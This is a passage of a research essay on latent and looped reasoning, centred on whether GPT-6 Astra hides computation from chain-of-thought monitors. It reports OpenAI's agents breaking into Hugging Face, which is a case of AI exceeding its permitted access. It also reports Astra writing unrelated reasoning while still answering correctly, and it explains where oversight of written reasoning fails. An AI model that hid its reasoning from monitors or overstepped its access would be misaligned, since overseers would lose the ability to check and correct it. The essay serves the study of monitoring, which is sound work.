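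Cheng and Zhang also located the components that do the search. The bottlenecked model has 20 components (16 attention heads and 4 feed-forward networks), and keeping only 8 of them preserved its choice on 90.9% of the longer puzzles. Removing those 8 reduced the agreement to 52.7%, and keeping 8 random components gave 55.8%. One attention head in the last layer finds statements by their first word and retrieves the second, so a thought that contains "b" brings back "c". A feed-forward network then helps add the new word to the next thought.

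Six thoughts were enough for puzzles with up to twelve links, and the model was about as accurate with five or seven. Cheng and Zhang describe the search as a "soft" loop, in which a thought can advance it by more than one link.

Several differences could explain why this model searches and Aswal and colleagues' Coconut apparently does not. Coconut started from a pretrained GPT-2, trained on about 18,000 puzzles whose written steps were gradually removed, and had access to the question when it answered. Hao and colleagues found that without this gradual removal, continuous thoughts were no better on ProsQA than training on answers alone, so Cheng and Zhang's model may have succeeded because it trained on many more puzzles.

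Their two designs differ only in access to the question. The bottleneck may have forced the model to learn to search during training, or it may only have made the search easier to detect. The full-latent model also did well on longer puzzles and depended little on the counting shortcut, so it may be searching too. It can still access the original question when it answers, which could hide the effect of moving a thought.

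## GPT-6 Astra: what can be tested from outside

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Two days earlier, the technology publication The Information reported that it is a looped model. Researchers outside the company have no access to Astra's weights, so they cannot ablate it, probe it or patch its states. They can only measure its behavior, most usefully on questions it has to answer without writing out any steps.

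### What OpenAI has confirmed

The Information cited a person with knowledge of Astra's development and called the technique recurrent depth, according to passages quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) reports that the article compared the design to Huginn's and said OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the written reasoning readable.

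Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours that the depth of computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". This limits how much looping there can be but does not establish whether there is any, and GPT-4's depth is not public.

Other statements by OpenAI staff suggest different answers about whether Astra loops. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* that several researchers said OpenAI had limited its use of looping, which implies that Astra does loop. But their colleague Tomek Korbak wrote that the day a leading company trains a large "recurrent (or otherwise unmonitorable)" model "is not today".

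The account of training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does not mention the architecture. Neither does Pachocki's essay *An Alien Mind* (2026), which came out three days after the release. OpenAI does not appear to have since published the design of Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November. The evidence for limited looping is therefore a credible report that OpenAI has partly acknowledged. The number of loops and the layers they repeat are unknown.

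### 99.9% against 7.8%

Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%, but they were tested with different set-ups. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the software in Sol's test discarded the model's reasoning after every action. In Astra's test, the software kept the reasoning and condensed long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much these settings raised Sol's score.

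ARC Prize tested Astra in both its standard set-up, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and the newer one.

| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Changing only the set-up moves Astra's best score by 37 points. Astra can work in steps even when it writes no reasoning before an action, because a game takes many turns and the result of each action goes back to the model as new input. Its score of 96.7% with no reasoning effort therefore does not by itself show latent reasoning.

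A large gap between the models remains, but no evidence shows that looping causes it. OpenAI's release page, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Astra and Sol differ in all of these, so Sol is not a matched control, which would differ only in the loop. Other companies' models have since come close to Astra's score. ARC Prize's *Results* (2026) lists 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Those models' designs are also secret, so their scores do not show that an unlooped model can do as well.

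### Fewer mistakes or hidden steps

OpenAI reports that Astra's chains of thought are shorter than Sol's and more often empty or nearly empty, and that this explains most of the drop in how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from them. When OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length, most of the gap closed, but a gap remained in tests of destructive actions and in one set of health questions.

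In a note on Astra and looped transformers, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) argues that looping is not the cause of Astra's fewer written reasoning steps. Reusing layers adds computation before each word, just as ordinary layers do, and does not stop a model from writing out its reasoning. A larger ordinary model could also need fewer written steps. Raschka's longer article, which Wallstreetcn (2026) published in Chinese translation, offers the simpler explanation that a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker relative of Sol, needs 80% more tokens to reach similar performance, yet nobody calls Sol less interpretable for using fewer.

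Fewer mistakes would remove dead ends and corrections from the text but leave the necessary steps, while hidden computation would remove some of those steps. Comparing the models on problems that both solve without a false start could help separate these explanations, since there would be no corrections to leave out.

Mowshowitz accepts that greater ability explains much of the drop but considers it too large for ability alone to explain. One reason is that OpenAI had found in March that reinforcement learning reduced its models' control over their chains of thought, whereas Astra's control grew during such training. He lists several possible causes, including looping, changes to the training data and accidental pressure on the written reasoning. Korbak attributes the drop to a jump in intelligence and rules out architecture, but OpenAI has not published an experiment that isolates the loop's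 effect.

Raschka's explanation is compatible with hidden computation, since a model can make fewer mistakes and also do more computation before each word. But fewer corrections cannot explain better answers when the model writes no reasoning, and outsiders can directly measure how well it answers under that condition.

### Questions with no room to write

In the basic test, the model must answer immediately, so any intermediate result has to stay in its latent states. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Greenblatt used this test on easy maths problems because opaque reasoning is a risk factor for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. The paper summarises the results as a 50% time horizon, the time people need for problems that the model gets right half the time.

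A time horizon is a poor measure of how many steps a problem takes. A problem may take a person three minutes because it needs one unusual idea or twenty easy calculations. A better test of depth holds the operations fixed and varies how many of them depend on one another.

Two further variations help to interpret the result. One adds filler text, such as a row of numbers, between the question and the answer. Like pause tokens, the filler adds room for parallel computation but no layers. The other repeats the question, so that the model can attend to the whole first copy as it processes the second. In the first copy, it processes the early words without access to the later ones.

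If either change raises accuracy, some of the model's limit came from a lack of room or from reading order rather than from depth. If neither does, the model may have reached its limit on dependent steps, or it may not have learned to use the extra text. The tests are therefore more informative when repeated on problems with different numbers of steps. Even then, they cannot show that the model uses a loop, because a deeper model without one could give the same results.

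With a closed model, the tester has to check that it produced no hidden reasoning text. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani (2026) found that Astra was much better than Sol at combining several facts to answer a question without writing out steps. OpenAI's interface reported zero reasoning tokens, and Astra sometimes got the hardest questions wrong, which would be less likely if it were writing hidden reasoning.

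### How far Astra gets

The UK AI Security Institute measured a time horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra on competition maths without written reasoning, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. OpenAI published the result with the institute's warning that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) tested Astra on 37 benchmarks and put its horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a range from 8 minutes to an hour. The same researchers had forecast, from data up to April 2026, that models would reach 30 minutes around the end of the decade. The largest gains came on tasks that need steps in sequence, such as following a chain of look-ups. But Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the benchmarks, so its limit is hard to locate.

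The best count of dependent steps comes from Baert (2026), in *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*. Each problem gives four variables and a list of updates, and the model must state one final value. One list starts from a = 8, b = 9, c = 2 and d = 3:

b = b − d, so b is 6

d = a + 1, so d is 9

b = b − c, so b is 4

c = d − b, so c is 5

The prompt contains only the updates, each followed by a blank filler comment such as "think: b is now ...". Astra handled lists about four times as long as Sol did, and seven times as long as GPT-4 did, before its accuracy fell to 50%.

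Baert then found that Astra could predict some results without doing every step. In whole-number division, for example, dividing any number from 8 to 15 by 8 gives 1, so the model doesn't need to work out the exact number first. Arithmetic modulo a composite number allowed a similar shortcut. To block these shortcuts, Baert built new versions, some using only swaps and others using addition, subtraction and a bitwise operation. All the models did worse on these, but Astra's lists were still about three times as long as the others'.

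If a model combines updates in pairs, as in a parallel scan, tripling the length of the list adds only about 1.6 rounds, so the required depth does not triple. At the rate Merrill and Sabharwal measured in small transformers, those rounds would take about eight more layers. That rate may not hold for a model like Astra, but the estimate shows that the scores are compatible with Pachocki's factor of two.

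The time horizon leads to a similar conclusion. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites an estimate from models with public weights that 1.3 times as many layers doubles the horizon. At that rate, doubling the layers would multiply the horizon by about six, close to the ninefold difference between Astra's and Sol's horizons. The estimate is uncertain, repeated layers probably help less than separate ones, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how Sol's depth compares with Astra's. Better training alone could also explain the gain.

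### A limit per word or per text

Baert raises a different possibility. To avoid repeating work, a transformer stores some of what each layer computed for earlier words, and attention reads these values when the model processes the next word. In an ordinary transformer, each layer reads only values from the same layer, so results from later layers can return to earlier layers only through written text.

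A looped model may break this rule if its loops share storage, an option that Huginn's designers describe. Suppose a model runs ten loops but keeps values for only five, so that loop 6 overwrites the values from loop 1. When the model processes the next word, its first loop reads what loop 6 computed for the previous word. Each further word can then add about five loops to the chain, even if it is filler. The "within a factor of two" claim could therefore hold for each word but not for the whole text.

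No public evidence shows that Astra shares storage in this way, and its results can be explained without it. Baert's problems list the updates in order, so a model of this kind could carry results forward as it reads. A useful behavioural test would add increasing amounts of filler after the last update. If Astra could complete more steps each time the filler grew, a path through the stored values would be more plausible, although extra parallel work could explain a modest gain.

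### What monitors can still see

Pachocki and other researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that written reasoning lets overseers look for intent to misbehave. This reasoning proved useful in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading it was one of the only ways to work out what had happened.

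OpenAI tested whether Astra can hide reasoning it needs. It gave Astra coding tasks with a maths problem to solve secretly on the side, which the model needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra solved some of these problems, but a monitor that read both its reasoning and its actions detected this every time. The result suggests that Astra's latent computation cannot yet replace long written reasoning. It is weaker evidence about misbehaviour that needs only a few steps, or about plans that a model can advance with innocent-looking notes.

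A model's control over what it writes in its chain of thought is a separate problem from the depth of its computation. Astra was asked a history question and told to think about anything else. It described sunlight on a wooden desk and still named the right official. Answering that question takes recall rather than a long hidden calculation, but the result means that a readable chain of thought may leave out what mattered to the answer, even when the model runs few loops.

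Many safety researchers worry less about Astra than about its successors. Ryan Greenblatt warns that OpenAI may have set the number of loops low and could easily raise it. An ordinary model can't be deepened as easily, because adding layers means more training. However, more loops do not always help, as the overthinking in smaller models showed. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind is not too worried about twice GPT-4's depth but fears a gradual move to many loops. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project has urged Pachocki to help set an industry standard.

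Pachocki agrees that the ability to rely on written reasoning is "progressively diminishing", but gives other causes: models increasingly mix reasoning with communication and tool use, are better at manipulating their own reasoning, and have become much smarter without written reasoning. If the last cause is right, a ban on looping would slow the loss of oversight but not stop it. Pachocki told reporters that OpenAI may have to monitor latent states as well or make its models write more (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Monitoring latent states would have the same problem as HRM's probes, which could read facts without showing that the model used them.

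### Tests that need the weights

OpenAI could settle some of these questions by publishing Astra's depth, its number of loops and how it stores values, but determining the effect of the loops would take experiments.

The easiest test would keep Astra's weights fixed and vary the number of loops it runs on problems like Baert's. If each extra loop let Astra complete a similar number of further steps, it would probably be using the loops in sequence. A drop in accuracy with fewer loops would be weaker evidence of this, as it was for Ouro. Running more loops than Astra normally uses would also show whether the number of loops works as the dial Greenblatt describes.

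To find out whether looping shortened the written reasoning, OpenAI would have to train matched models, probably much smaller than Astra, on the same data and with the same reinforcement learning. One would loop, and another would have the same depth in separate layers. If both wrote equally short reasoning at equal accuracy, that would strongly support Raschka's view that looping has no special effect. A third, shallower model would show how much depth itself matters.

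Neither experiment would show that later loops use earlier results. OpenAI or an auditor with access could test this by patching a state in the list above. After the first update, b is 6. If they replaced the part of the state that holds this value with one that holds 7, a model working through the list should then get 5 for b and 4 for c. If c stayed at 5, Astra might have computed it another way or recomputed it from the original text.
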